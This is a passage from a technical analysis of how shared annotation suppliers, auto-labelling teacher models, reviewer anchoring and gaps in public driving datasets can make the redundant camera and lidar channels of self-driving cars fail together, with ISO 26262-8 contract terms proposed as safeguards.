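A developer with two annotation contracts can't claim to have different teams if both suppliers use the same people.

According to Contrary Research, about 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela label data for Scale through its subsidiary Remotasks. A customer that treated Scale and Remotasks as separate suppliers would be counting the same workforce twice.

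Some annotators may also work for several unrelated companies, since freelancers can register on more than one platform. None of the sources cited here documents this for driving data, and none identifies a person who labelled data for two channels of one vehicle.

Even two projects at the same supplier may have few annotators in common. If each project drew 500 people at random from a pool of 240,000, the expected number working on both would be

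500 × 500 / 240,000 ≈ 1.

But labelling lidar data takes training. If only 2,000 people in the pool had that training and both projects drew from them, the expected overlap would be 125 people, or a quarter of each team. There are fewer trainers, supervisors and staff who revise guidelines, so the projects are more likely to share them, and a mistake by one of these people affects many more labels than a mistake by an annotator.

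Confidentiality rules might not separate the teams either. A supplier has a strong reason to keep Google's projects apart from Meta's, but less reason to separate one carmaker's camera and lidar projects. It may assign the same experienced staff to both because they already know the customer.

Shared software could also link the two channels. Sacra, another firm that researches companies for investors, says that Scale's contractors label more images per hour as its pre-labelling models improve. Scale charges per unit of labelled data, so it earns more from the same workforce when labelling is faster. Scale AI's *Automotive Data Engine* also advertises a general perception model for driving. Using one such model for both channels would link them even if they had separate annotators.

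| Possible link between channels | What the public evidence shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation company | Scale named General Motors and Toyota Research Institute as customers | That two channels in one car used Scale's labels |
| Annotators | Scale draws on a large workforce through Remotasks | That the same people label for both channels or for rival suppliers |
| Guideline | An annotation company revises its customers' guidelines | That it introduces the same mistake into two of them |
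| Pre-labelling model | Scale uses such models to speed up labelling | That one model's omissions remain in both channels' labels |

Using the same supplier could therefore cause two networks to fail together, but it does not prove that they share a defect. To prove that, an analyst would have to find the same wrong labels in both datasets, trace them to the supplier's staff, rules or tools, and show that both networks fail on such inputs. None of the sources above reports anyone doing all three.

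### Supplier selection under ISO 26262-8

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes, and its clause 5 deals with development shared by several companies. It has no special rules for annotation. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for data, but Part 8 covers the contract between customer and supplier.

Clause 5 first requires the customer to evaluate whether a supplier can develop products of comparable complexity and safety integrity level. Evidence can include the supplier's quality management system, its past performance and the results of earlier safety assessments. The request for quotation must include a description of the product, its safety requirements and a request that the supplier comply with ISO 26262.

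These criteria suit a company that builds brake controllers better than an annotation company, which may never have undergone a safety assessment and whose output has no integrity level of its own. A quality expert at an annotation company also told Saeeda and colleagues that there is no universal benchmark for comparing providers.

A carmaker can gather its own evidence about annotation suppliers by running a paid trial. It gives each candidate the same few hundred scenes, including difficult ones such as a kneeling driver, a tram and a construction worker, and compares their labels with reference labels that its safety team has checked. If it plans to use two suppliers, it should also look at which scenes both get wrong.

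### The development interface agreement

Once the customer has chosen a supplier, the two must sign a development interface agreement. It names a safety manager on each side and divides activities and responsibilities between the customer and the supplier. It also specifies the information and documents they exchange and the processes and tools they use. During development, the supplier must report problems that threaten the agreed plan or the safety requirements. The rules apply at every level of the supply chain, so a supplier must make similar arrangements with its own subcontractors.

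Applying this to labels raises two difficulties. First, Clause 5 does not cover work that gives the supplier no responsibility for safety, and a company could argue that annotation is such work. The carmaker can settle this by stating in the contract that the labels are safety-related. Second, each agreement covers one customer and one supplier, while a common-cause failure involves two channels. The camera and lidar suppliers may not know of each other, so each has to disclose enough for the carmaker to compare them. If tier-1 companies hire the annotators, they have to pass this information to the carmaker.

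The draft below shows what an annotation agreement could contain. The middle column summarises what Part 8 requires of suppliers in general, and the right-hand column adds terms that Part 8 does not require.

| Subject | Required by ISO 26262-8 | Additional terms for annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline ownership | A division of activities and responsibilities | The carmaker owns the guideline and approves every change, including simplifications and translations |
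| Guideline versions | An agreed list of information and documents to exchange | Each label carries the version of the guideline that the annotator followed, and after a change the supplier lists the earlier deliveries it affects |
| Subcontractors | Corresponding arrangements at each level of the supply chain | The supplier names every company and platform that provides annotators, and asks for consent before adding one |
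| Staff separation | No rule about separate staff for redundant channels | Nobody labels, reviews, supervises or revises guidelines for both channels |
| Tools | Agreement on supporting processes and tools | The supplier records tool versions and settings, such as the minimum box size, and identifies any model that proposes labels |
| Quality checks | Agreement on who carries out which safety activities | The supplier checks a fixed share of labels and may not reduce it without consent |
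| Error reporting | Reports of problems that threaten the plan or the safety requirements | The supplier reports any recurring label error within five working days and lists the affected deliveries |
| Change of supplier | No specific rule about a change in the annotation company's ownership | The supplier announces a change of ownership and hands over guidelines, questions and label histories if the contract ends |

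Several additions respond to problems from the interviews. The approval rule would stop an annotation company from revising a guideline without the carmaker's knowledge, and the rule on quality checks would stop it from halving the checks without telling the carmaker. Practitioners in *RE for AI in Practice* asked for a record of which deliveries followed which version of the guidelines. The five-day limit is arbitrary, and the parties would have to negotiate it.

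Staff separation is the hardest term to enforce, especially across two companies. Exchanging lists of names would reveal personal data and business secrets. Instead, each company could use the same secret key to convert a stable identifier, such as a worker's tax number, into a code, and send only the codes to an independent auditor. A code on both lists would show that the same person works for both channels. The check would miss people who share an account or work under someone else's name.

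ISO 26262 has rules on independence between people, but their purpose is to ensure that those who review or assess safety work are sufficiently independent of those who produced it.

With strict separation, a team could also miss useful answers to the other team's questions. The suppliers should therefore send questions about the guideline to the carmaker and not to each other. The carmaker can then decide whether to answer one team or both, and record the decision so that an analyst can later find every rule the two datasets share.

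Errors should be reported in a similar way. If the camera supplier discovers that its tool deleted all boxes below a certain size, it should tell the carmaker, who can ask whether the lidar supplier uses the same tool. The tool may also have damaged the data of other customers, whose contracts keep their projects secret. The agreement can require the camera supplier to warn all of them about the fault without revealing whose data exposed it.

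The contract term on changing suppliers should also require a new analysis of dependent failures before labelling resumes. If the camera work moves to the company that already labels the lidar data, the staff rule has to apply within that company. The carmaker can ask for separate annotators and supervisors there, but may have to accept that both teams use the same tool.

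## Automatic pre-labelling of driving data

Two annotation teams may share a pre-labelling model, which proposes labels for people to check. In auto-labelling, the proposed labels go straight into the training data. The model that proposes the labels is called the teacher, and the networks trained on them are its students. One teacher can supply the labels for both the camera and lidar channels of a car.

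### Waymo's 3D Auto Labeling

A network in a moving car must detect a pedestrian within a fraction of a second, using only what the sensors have recorded so far. A network in a data centre can process the whole recording, including later frames in which a half-hidden van comes into full view. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, used this advantage to build a labelling system at the self-driving company Waymo. It uses only lidar data and works in four steps:

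1. A detector proposes boxes in every frame, using the points from five consecutive lidar scans. It processes each scene at ten different rotations and merges the results.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object from frame to frame.
3. The system collects all the lidar points in and around those boxes for as long as the object was visible, and a simple classifier decides whether the object moved.
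4. For a parked car, a network merges the points from all frames and fits a single box. For a moving object, another network refines the box in each frame, using points from neighbouring frames and the path of the boxes over time.

On the Waymo Open Dataset, the system's average precision for vehicles was 84.5, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A single-frame version of the detector, fast enough to run in real time, scored 74.6.

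To compare the system with people, Qi and colleagues had three experienced annotators relabel five recordings. Measured against the dataset's original labels, the annotators scored 86.5 on average and the system scored 85.4. A later system, described in *DetZero* (2023), scored 3.8 points above the annotators on the same five recordings. But *DetZero* notes that the annotators had relabelled single frames, while the original labels drew on several, which put the annotators at a disadvantage. Qi and colleagues' comparison also covered only vehicles, so it gives little evidence about pedestrians.

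The automatic labels were good enough to train other networks. Qi and colleagues trained a teacher network on human labels for a tenth of the training recordings and used it to label the rest. A student network trained on both sets of labels scored 70.0 for vehicles when tested against human labels, compared with 71.2 for one trained entirely on human labels and 64.3 for one trained on only the human-labelled tenth.

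The system's failures included people in rare poses, such as sitting, and objects that were mostly hidden. Later frames help the system label a person who steps out from behind a bus, but not one who sits on the kerb for the whole recording. The kneeling driver could cause the same difficulty, even if the guideline includes kneeling people.

### Labelling with general-purpose models

Newer labelling systems often use vision-language models, which process images and text and have knowledge from much broader training. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes such a system at the self-driving company Aurora. The system identifies a vehicle's make, model and generation from camera images and gives its factory dimensions, which set the size of the box that annotators then correct. Of five vision-language models, the best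 identified 98% of vehicles correctly and the weakest 74%.

The amount of human checking varies. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, the model Qwen3-VL generates labels for the context of each scene, and people review a random half of them. The labelling for *SteerVLA* (2026), a driving model, is fully automatic. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), human annotators wrote explanations of driving decisions, and a second annotator checked each one.

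According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains smaller student models on the outputs of separate teacher models for driving, simulation and evaluation, all adapted from one foundation model. If the foundation model overlooked a certain kind of pedestrian, the student that drives and the student that evaluates the driving could both overlook it too. Waymo (2026) also describes an independent AI-based layer in the car that monitors every proposed trajectory. This layer can catch an inherited mistake only if it has not learned the same one from its own training.

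### How a teacher's mistake reaches every student

If a lidar-based teacher leaves out people who sit or kneel, a lidar student learns to treat their shapes as background. A camera student trained on the same boxes, projected into its images, learns to ignore the same people. The image may show a kneeling driver clearly, but training penalises the student for detecting a person who has no label. Qi and colleagues suggest that camera data could resolve some of their system's hard cases, but this would help a camera student only if the camera data went into the teacher.

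As with human labels, students tend to learn whichever label is most frequent. If the teacher misses 30% of kneeling people roughly at random, a student can outperform it, but if the teacher misses 70%, students will probably copy the mistake.

*DetZero* offers some evidence that student models learn a teacher's omissions. Its automatic labels contained fewer pedestrians than human labels, especially at long range, and a student trained on them produced fewer false alarms than one trained only on human labels. However, a student that has learned to ignore faint, distant shapes may also miss real pedestrians.

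The same automatic label can also affect two parts of one system. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, describes a network that learns from an automatically labelled map of the drivable area. The training software uses the same map to score candidate paths, and these scores become the labels for the part of the network that plans the route. If the map marks a pavement as road, one part of the network learns that it is road, and the planning part learns that driving on it is acceptable.

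Two labelling processes may share less obvious inputs. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for producing driving data, two annotation lines use the same raw recordings and the same basic labels. If a developer trained one redundant channel on the output of each line, the two channels would still share a source of error.

*Reason or Recite* (2026) examined 44,040 traffic-video training annotations generated with the language models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4. At least 10% of the explanations in scene descriptions referred to captions or notes that the labelling models had received but the model being trained would not. Any model trained on these annotations could learn to justify its answers with evidence it doesn't have.

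### Reviewers who start from a proposal

Human review can remove a teacher model's mistakes, but the proposed label also influences the reviewer. People's judgements tend to move towards a value they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. One researcher in the Chalmers-led interviews complained that annotators trusted automated tools too much. Experiments give better evidence of the size of the effect.

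Proposals save the most time where labelling involves a lot of drawing. In *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, experts took a median of 69 seconds to correct an automatic outline on a medical scan and 602 seconds to draw one from scratch. The corrected outlines also received better grades. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people each labelled five videos with proposals and five without, and proposals cut the mean time by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators working on subjective tasks readily adopted suggestions but saved no time.

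Studies disagree about whether correcting automatic labels gives worse results than labelling from scratch. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, compared the two methods using five trained students and the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Where the versions differed, the fifth student, who did not know where the labels came from, preferred the one made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), also a study of grammar labelling, found that starting from automatic labels made annotators faster and more consistent without reducing quality.

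Gutiérrez and colleagues found no large shift away from the human consensus either. However, they built each video's consensus from all six of its annotations, including those made with proposals, so an error from the proposals could have become part of the consensus.

In other experiments, researchers plant errors and count how many of them people miss. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

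| Planted error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Misread digits | 18% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 23% |
| Figure that broke the annotation rules | 69% |

The last type is the closest to the kneeling driver, since a reviewer must understand the rule to recognise the error. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no measurable difference. People rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to enter the correct ones themselves. The same may happen with driving data, where adding a missing pedestrian means drawing a new box. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. No group worked without proposals, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes participants would have made on their own.

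Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes on driving images from KITTI. Without guidance, people mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left alone those the detector was least certain about. When the boxes' colours showed how uncertain the detector was, people concentrated on the uncertain ones. They worked 7.2% faster, and their boxes' overlap with carefully made reference boxes rose from 88.3% to 89.0%.

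A colour cue can't draw attention to a person the detector missed, because there is no box to colour. The study also scored only objects for which the detector had proposed a box, so it did not measure how often reviewers add missing boxes. *OpenVeil* (2026), a tool for finding people in video unrelated to driving, gives a rough indication of how often they do. Its reviewer spent a median of 0.6 seconds per frame, removed 1,763 of 6,362 proposed boxes and added only 18. The model may have missed very few people, or the reviewer may have overlooked the same ones.

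### A simple model of the error loop

Labelling can become a loop in which a teacher labels new recordings, people correct some of its mistakes, and the next teacher trains on the result. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong after a given round, g the share of new errors that each round adds, and c the share of inherited errors that reviewers catch. Then

next error rate = (1 − c)e + g.

The error rate stops changing when the errors that reviewers remove, ce, equal the new ones, g. It therefore settles at

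e = g/c.

The table shows what happens if the first teacher starts with perfect labels and each round adds errors to 1% of them.

| Share of inherited errors caught (c) | Error rate after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.94% | 2.00% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 3.36% | 4.46% | 5% |
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | None below 100% |

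If reviewers check only a random half of the labels, as with the context labels in *AnchorReasoning*, they can catch at most half of the errors, so c can't exceed 0.5. If they also catch only 31% of the errors in that half, c falls to about 0.16 and the error rate settles at about 6.5%. The 31% comes from Beck and colleagues' rule-based errors, and reviewers of driving data may do better or worse.

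A single value of c obscures the errors that matter most. Suppose nine tenths of new errors are obvious and the rest are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 2% of the subtle ones. The average catch rate for new errors is 81%, which suggests a final error rate of about 1.2%. But the obvious errors settle at 0.9%/0.9, or 1%, and the subtle ones at 0.1%/0.02, or 5%, for a total of 6%. The subtle errors build up slowly, reaching only 0.9% after ten rounds, so early quality checks could look reassuring.

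The model ignores correct labels that reviewers wrongly change, and it assumes that g and c stay the same from round to round, although better teachers should make fewer new errors. It also treats every inherited error as permanent until a reviewer catches it, although training can average out irregular errors. A wrong rule, by contrast, can affect every kneeling person in the first round, so its errors need not accumulate gradually.

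### The case for auto-labelling

The loop model leaves out the human errors that a teacher removes. A teacher's accuracy doesn't drop at the end of a shift as a tired annotator's can, and it can learn the correct pattern from labels that contain random slips. In Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained on KITTI's human labels produced boxes that overlapped the reference boxes by 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the human labels themselves. At Aurora, annotators had made one box 0.62 metres too short because another object hid part of the vehicle. The vision-language model identified the vehicle as a Volvo XC90 and gave the correct length.

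For a single channel, replacing many random errors with fewer systematic ones is usually an improvement, but it can make a redundant system worse. Suppose two channels trained on separate human labels each fail on 2% of inputs, independently. They fail together on 0.04%. Now suppose one teacher labels the data for both, and each channel's failure rate drops to about 1%. Half of those failures come from the teacher's mistakes and affect both channels, and the other half are independent. The joint failure probability is then

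0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² = 0.00502,

or about 0.5%. Each channel fails half as often as before, but both fail together more than twelve times as often. A developer who judges the teacher only by the accuracy of each student would see an improvement.

### Blind labelling of a random sample

A developer can measure how many errors remain after review by having annotators label a random sample of recordings without seeing the automatic labels. Where these blind labels differ from the corrected ones, a third person decides which is right. The comparison also shows whether reviewers tend to accept certain kinds of mistakes.

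A random sample is good at finding common errors but not rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 people in the recordings is a kneeling driver without a box, a blind sample of 5,000 people has only a 39% chance of including at least one. The developer can improve the odds by adding scenes to the sample with poses that the teacher is known to handle badly, such as sitting.

Blind annotators who follow the old guideline would still leave out the kneeling driver. To find and correct label errors, the method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) asks annotators separate questions, such as whether an object is a human and what the person is doing, instead of asking them what counts as a pedestrian. The answers would record a kneeling driver however the guideline defines a pedestrian, but only if a person or a program had already marked the driver as an object to ask about.

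### A different teacher for each channel

Berzak and colleagues' experiment suggests how much a second teacher helps. The table shows the percentage of words each parser analysed correctly according to each of three sets of labels.

| Labels used for scoring | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected output of the Turbo parser | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected output of the RBG parser | 84.4% | 87.9% |

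Each parser scored an average of 6.3 points higher on labels made from its own output than on labels made from scratch. The gain was 2.5 points, about 40% as large, on labels made from the other parser's output.

Part of the remaining gain may be harmless, because the judges had little or no preference for the human labels made from scratch where both parsers agreed on a different label. Both parsers had also learned from the same labelled sentences, so teachers with separate training data might have less in common.

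The vision-language models at Aurora sometimes failed on the same vehicle but gave different wrong answers. All five misidentified a partly hidden Toyota Sienna minivan as various Toyota SUVs. Comparing the exact vehicle names could expose the uncertainty, but comparing only the vehicle types would show all five agreeing on the wrong answer. A developer using two teacher models should therefore compare their detailed outputs and send disagreements to a person.

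Different teachers can also follow the same labelling convention. On Waymo's dataset, the boxes from Aurora's method were nearly always narrower than the human ones, apparently because the human labels included wing mirrors and the factory dimensions used by the method did not. If two teachers used factory dimensions, both channels could learn to underestimate how much space a car takes up.

### Human-only labels for tests

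Test labels need the strictest separation from the teacher model. If reviewers accept the teacher's mistakes in the test data, student models that repeat those mistakes are scored as correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* compared a language model's scores against two sets of labels, one from unaided annotators and one from annotators who had used the model's suggestions. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was higher against the second set by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

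*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how the choice of test labels can change a study's conclusion. In the study, 51 school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against labels from the public collection the AI was trained on. When the answers were scored against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that could have been due to chance. The second comparison left out 23 images that the panel considered indeterminate, so the smaller effect may partly reflect the smaller set of images.

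People should label test data from scratch instead of approving a model's proposals, because objects the model missed can stay unlabelled when people only approve its output. Labels made from scratch also need checking. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated KITTI and counted 60% more objects than the original human labels contained, including objects in regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. On Cityscapes they counted 5% more.

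## What public driving datasets leave out

Annotators can add objects that others skipped in old recordings, as Penquitt and colleagues did for KITTI, but only if the test cars recorded those objects. Two channels trained on different recordings can still both fail on the same road users if neither dataset includes them.

### Six datasets compared

Six widely used datasets show roughly how far such gaps overlap. Four of them, KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and Waymo Open, were mentioned earlier. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents street scenes recorded by the self-driving company Argo AI. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents video clips uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers.

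| Dataset | Places | Amount | Weather and light | Sensors | Classes labelled / tested | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and nearby countryside | 1.5 hours | Clear, daytime | Stereo cameras, 1 lidar | 8 / 3 | Objects outside the front camera's view |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | 25,000 images | No heavy rain, snow or night | Stereo camera | 30 / 19 | Animals and pushchairs, which fall into a catch-all class that tests ignore |
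| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours | 19% rain, 12% night | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 23 / 10 | Objects without a single lidar or radar point |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 6.4 hours | Some rain, 10% night | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 4 / 4 | Marked no-label zones, and objects beyond 75 metres in the lidar data |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 4.2 hours | Sun, rain and snow | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 30 / 26 | Objects more than 5 metres from the drivable area |
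| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | 1,100 hours | Rain, snow, about half at night | 1 camera | 10 / 10 | All but one frame of most clips |

The six datasets come almost entirely from Germany, the United States and Singapore. None lists a location in Africa or South America. Traffic also differs within a country. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit.

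The sizes of the datasets are hard to compare. BDD100K has by far the most video, but for object detection its annotators labelled only one frame from each 40-second clip. The nuScenes team picked 1,000 interesting scenes from 15 hours of driving, and Wilson and colleagues looked for crowded streets and unusual behaviour. A failure rate measured on such scenes differs from the rate a car would have in ordinary traffic.

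### Road users without a class

A labelling scheme can obscure or exclude people whom the cameras recorded, such as wheelchair users. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) puts them in the class "rider", together with cyclists, skateboarders and people in convertibles. In nuScenes they have their own class, but according to *data card nuScenes*, it contains only 503 boxes, or 0.04% of the total. Caesar and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than 10,000 boxes from the nuScenes detection task, which removed wheelchair users along with pushchairs, animals, ambulances and police cars.

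A network trained for that task may learn to ignore both wheelchair users and the kneeling driver without lowering its test score. KITTI, Waymo Open and BDD100K have no separate class for wheelchair users. Their annotators may have labelled some wheelchair users as pedestrians, and a network may detect them well, but nobody can measure this from the published classes.

Wilson and colleagues designed Argoverse 2 partly because existing datasets did not allow tests on wheelchairs and pushchairs. Twenty-six of its 30 classes have at least 6,000 bounding boxes each. The newer *Mixed Signals* dataset (2025) has separate classes for emergency vehicles and portable personal mobility vehicles.

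Rules about unclear objects also remove difficult cases. Cityscapes annotators marked anything they could not identify as "void". When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% when void pixels were excluded. Leaving out void pixels makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that networks are neither trained nor tested on whatever the annotators found hardest to identify.

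The nuScenes rule about lidar and radar points is riskier for a redundant system. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team discarded boxes without any such points because the objects were probably hidden or far away. But if a person is visible in the image and returns no lidar or radar points, the lidar network has nothing to detect, and the camera network learns from the missing box to ignore the person too. Waymo's annotators labelled camera images separately, which avoids this problem.

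Privacy checks can also remove dangerous cases. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 images, Fong and colleagues reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and deleted about 50 in which people were too close to the camera.

### Counting the overlaps

Six datasets form 15 pairs. For each of six gaps, the table shows how many pairs have the gap in both datasets. For wheelchair users and pushchairs, a dataset has the gap if its tests include no such class.

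| Gap | Datasets with the gap | Pairs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | KITTI, Cityscapes | 1 of 15 |
| Snow | KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes, Waymo Open | 6 of 15 |
| Left-hand traffic | All except nuScenes | 10 of 15 |
| Wheelchair users | All except Argoverse 2 | 10 of 15 |
| Pushchairs | All except Argoverse 2 | 10 of 15 |
| Africa and South America | All six | 15 of 15 |

A developer who trains one channel on KITTI and the other on Cityscapes ends up with all six gaps in both. nuScenes and Waymo Open share four gaps, although different companies recorded them in different cities. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 share only the last one. The choice of the second dataset therefore matters more than its size. Even with the best pair, only one channel has been trained on snow or wheelchair users, so redundancy gives little protection if that channel fails.

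Pooling the datasets to train both channels doesn't fill a gap that every dataset has, and it can blur the distinctions between classes. A wheelchair user is a "rider" in Cityscapes but has a separate class in nuScenes, so someone has to reconcile the labels before training. The easiest way is to keep only the broad classes that all the datasets share, but this discards the detail that Argoverse 2 was meant to add. If nobody reconciles the labels, the network will tend to learn the more frequent one.

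### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, measured how well detectors transfer between datasets. They trained a lidar-based detector separately on KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, Lyft Level 5 and the first Argoverse dataset, then tested each version on all five. The table gives average precision for nearby, mostly unobstructed cars. A predicted box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by more than 70%.

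| Training data | Score on KITTI | Score on Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse (first version) | 33.9 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 36.7 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 39.4 | 64.7 |
| Waymo Open | 13.1 | 85.3 |

The detectors found most of the cars, but they scored very low, mainly because their boxes were the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues accepted overlaps below 40% on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. When they gave each car found by the KITTI-trained detector its true size, the score on Waymo Open rose from 11.9 to 77.1, which closed 89% of the gap. For emergency braking, a box of the wrong size is usually a smaller failure than a missed car, so the raw scores overstate the danger.

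The size error also took little effort to reduce. Wang and colleagues enlarged the cars in KITTI's training scenes to match Waymo's average and trained the detector further, which raised its score to 53.3 without new labels. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it to 70.9. These results cover only cars. Wang and colleagues expected the correction to help less with pedestrians, because their sizes differ less between datasets.

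Wilson and colleagues later also found a loss of accuracy, in a program that predicts where vehicles will go and is scored on the best of its six guesses. On the first Argoverse dataset, that guess ended an average of 1.14 metres from the true position when the program had trained on the same dataset, and 2.05 metres away when it had trained on a preliminary version of Argoverse 2. This result is harder to interpret because the two training sets differed in their cities, their choice of scenes and how far ahead the program had to predict (3 seconds in one, 6 in the other).

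### Real differences and labelling conventions

Car sales data help separate real differences in car size from differences in how annotators draw boxes. Wang and colleagues found that new cars in the United States were on average 0.75 metres longer and 0.14 metres wider than those in Germany. The boxes in the other four datasets were 0.78 metres longer and 0.37 metres wider than KITTI's. Real differences in car size can therefore explain nearly all of the extra length but less than half of the extra width.

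Labelling conventions could explain some of the other 0.23 metres. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions* include an example rule that excludes side mirrors from boxes, whereas Waymo's boxes appear to include them. The comparison is rough because KITTI's recordings date from 2011 and the sales figures cover the four years before the study.

Labelling conventions also affect which objects count as cars. Annotators labelled Ford F-Series pickups as cars in Argoverse but labelled some as trucks in nuScenes. Waymo Open has one class for all vehicles, so a detector trained on it tends to report lorries as cars, which lowers its score on other datasets.

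Tests within a single dataset show the effect of real differences more clearly, because the labelling rules stay the same. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* compares detectors trained on data from San Francisco with detectors trained on data from Phoenix and Mountain View. The scores below are similar to average precision but also take heading accuracy into account.

| Training data | Vehicles, San Francisco | Vehicles, Phoenix and Mountain View | Pedestrians, San Francisco | Pedestrians, Phoenix and Mountain View |
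|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| Phoenix and Mountain View | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| All three cities | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

Training on scenes from a different place than the test scenes lowered scores for vehicles by about 7 points. It lowered scores for pedestrians in San Francisco by 18 points, but part of that drop comes from having less data, since the training scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View contained 210,000 pedestrian boxes and those from San Francisco contained 2 million.

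Lighting makes a similar difference. Yu and colleagues trained detectors on 30,000 BDD100K images each. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 on daytime test images but 23.6 on the others, most of which were taken at night. A detector trained on a random mixture scored 29.5 and 26.0, so replacing some of the daytime training images raised the score on the other images by 2.4 points and lowered the daytime score by 1.1.

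Some conditions are hard for both cameras and lidar. Caesar and colleagues tested two camera detectors and one lidar detector on the night scenes in nuScenes. The camera detectors scored 55% and 58% lower than they did on all scenes, and the lidar detector scored 36% lower. A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness alone can't explain its lower score. Night scenes may contain a different mix of objects, and the training data included few night scenes. Scenes that are hard for both channels would make the covariance of their difficulty functions positive, but Caesar and colleagues scored each detector separately and did not count how often two detectors missed the same object.

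### Shared ODD assumptions and two road incidents

Labelling rules often build in assumptions about how the road users in an ODD behave. In Argoverse 2, a person sitting on a front porch gets no box if the porch is more than 5 metres from the drivable area. This saves work, since most people on porches stay there. But a child who runs 5 metres at 3 metres per second reaches the road in 1.7 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres in that time. If both channels learned from labels with this limit, both may recognise the child only at the last moment.

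Behavioural assumptions can also come from sources other than a system's training data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crossing. Wang and colleagues cite her death when they warn about biases that detectors learn from narrow datasets.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The board also found that the system's design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It did not trace the crash to training data.

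A second detector would have helped little if its output had gone to software with the same assumption about where people cross. More varied recordings might not have been enough either. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 include jaywalkers by design, but a developer can train on such scenes and still write a prediction rule that expects pedestrians only at crossings. An analyst therefore has to check the assumptions in both the datasets and the software that combines and interprets the channels.

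The second incident is Waymo's recall of its robotaxi software in December 2025, after cars had driven past stopped school buses. The recall concerned a software fault, and the public record does not trace it to training data or labels. Waymo Open puts school buses in the same class as every other vehicle, and of the five datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, only the first Argoverse has a separate class for them. However, a public research dataset does not show what Waymo's commercial system learned from, and a car can recognise a school bus and still pass it because of a mistake in its driving rules.

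Gaps in public datasets are likewise weak evidence of gaps in companies' private data. *STELLAR* (2026) trained detection models on more than 50 million driving examples, far more than the labelled frames in any of the six datasets. A collection that large probably contains many wheelchair users, but whether they have useful labels depends on the class list.

### Targeted collection or another similar dataset

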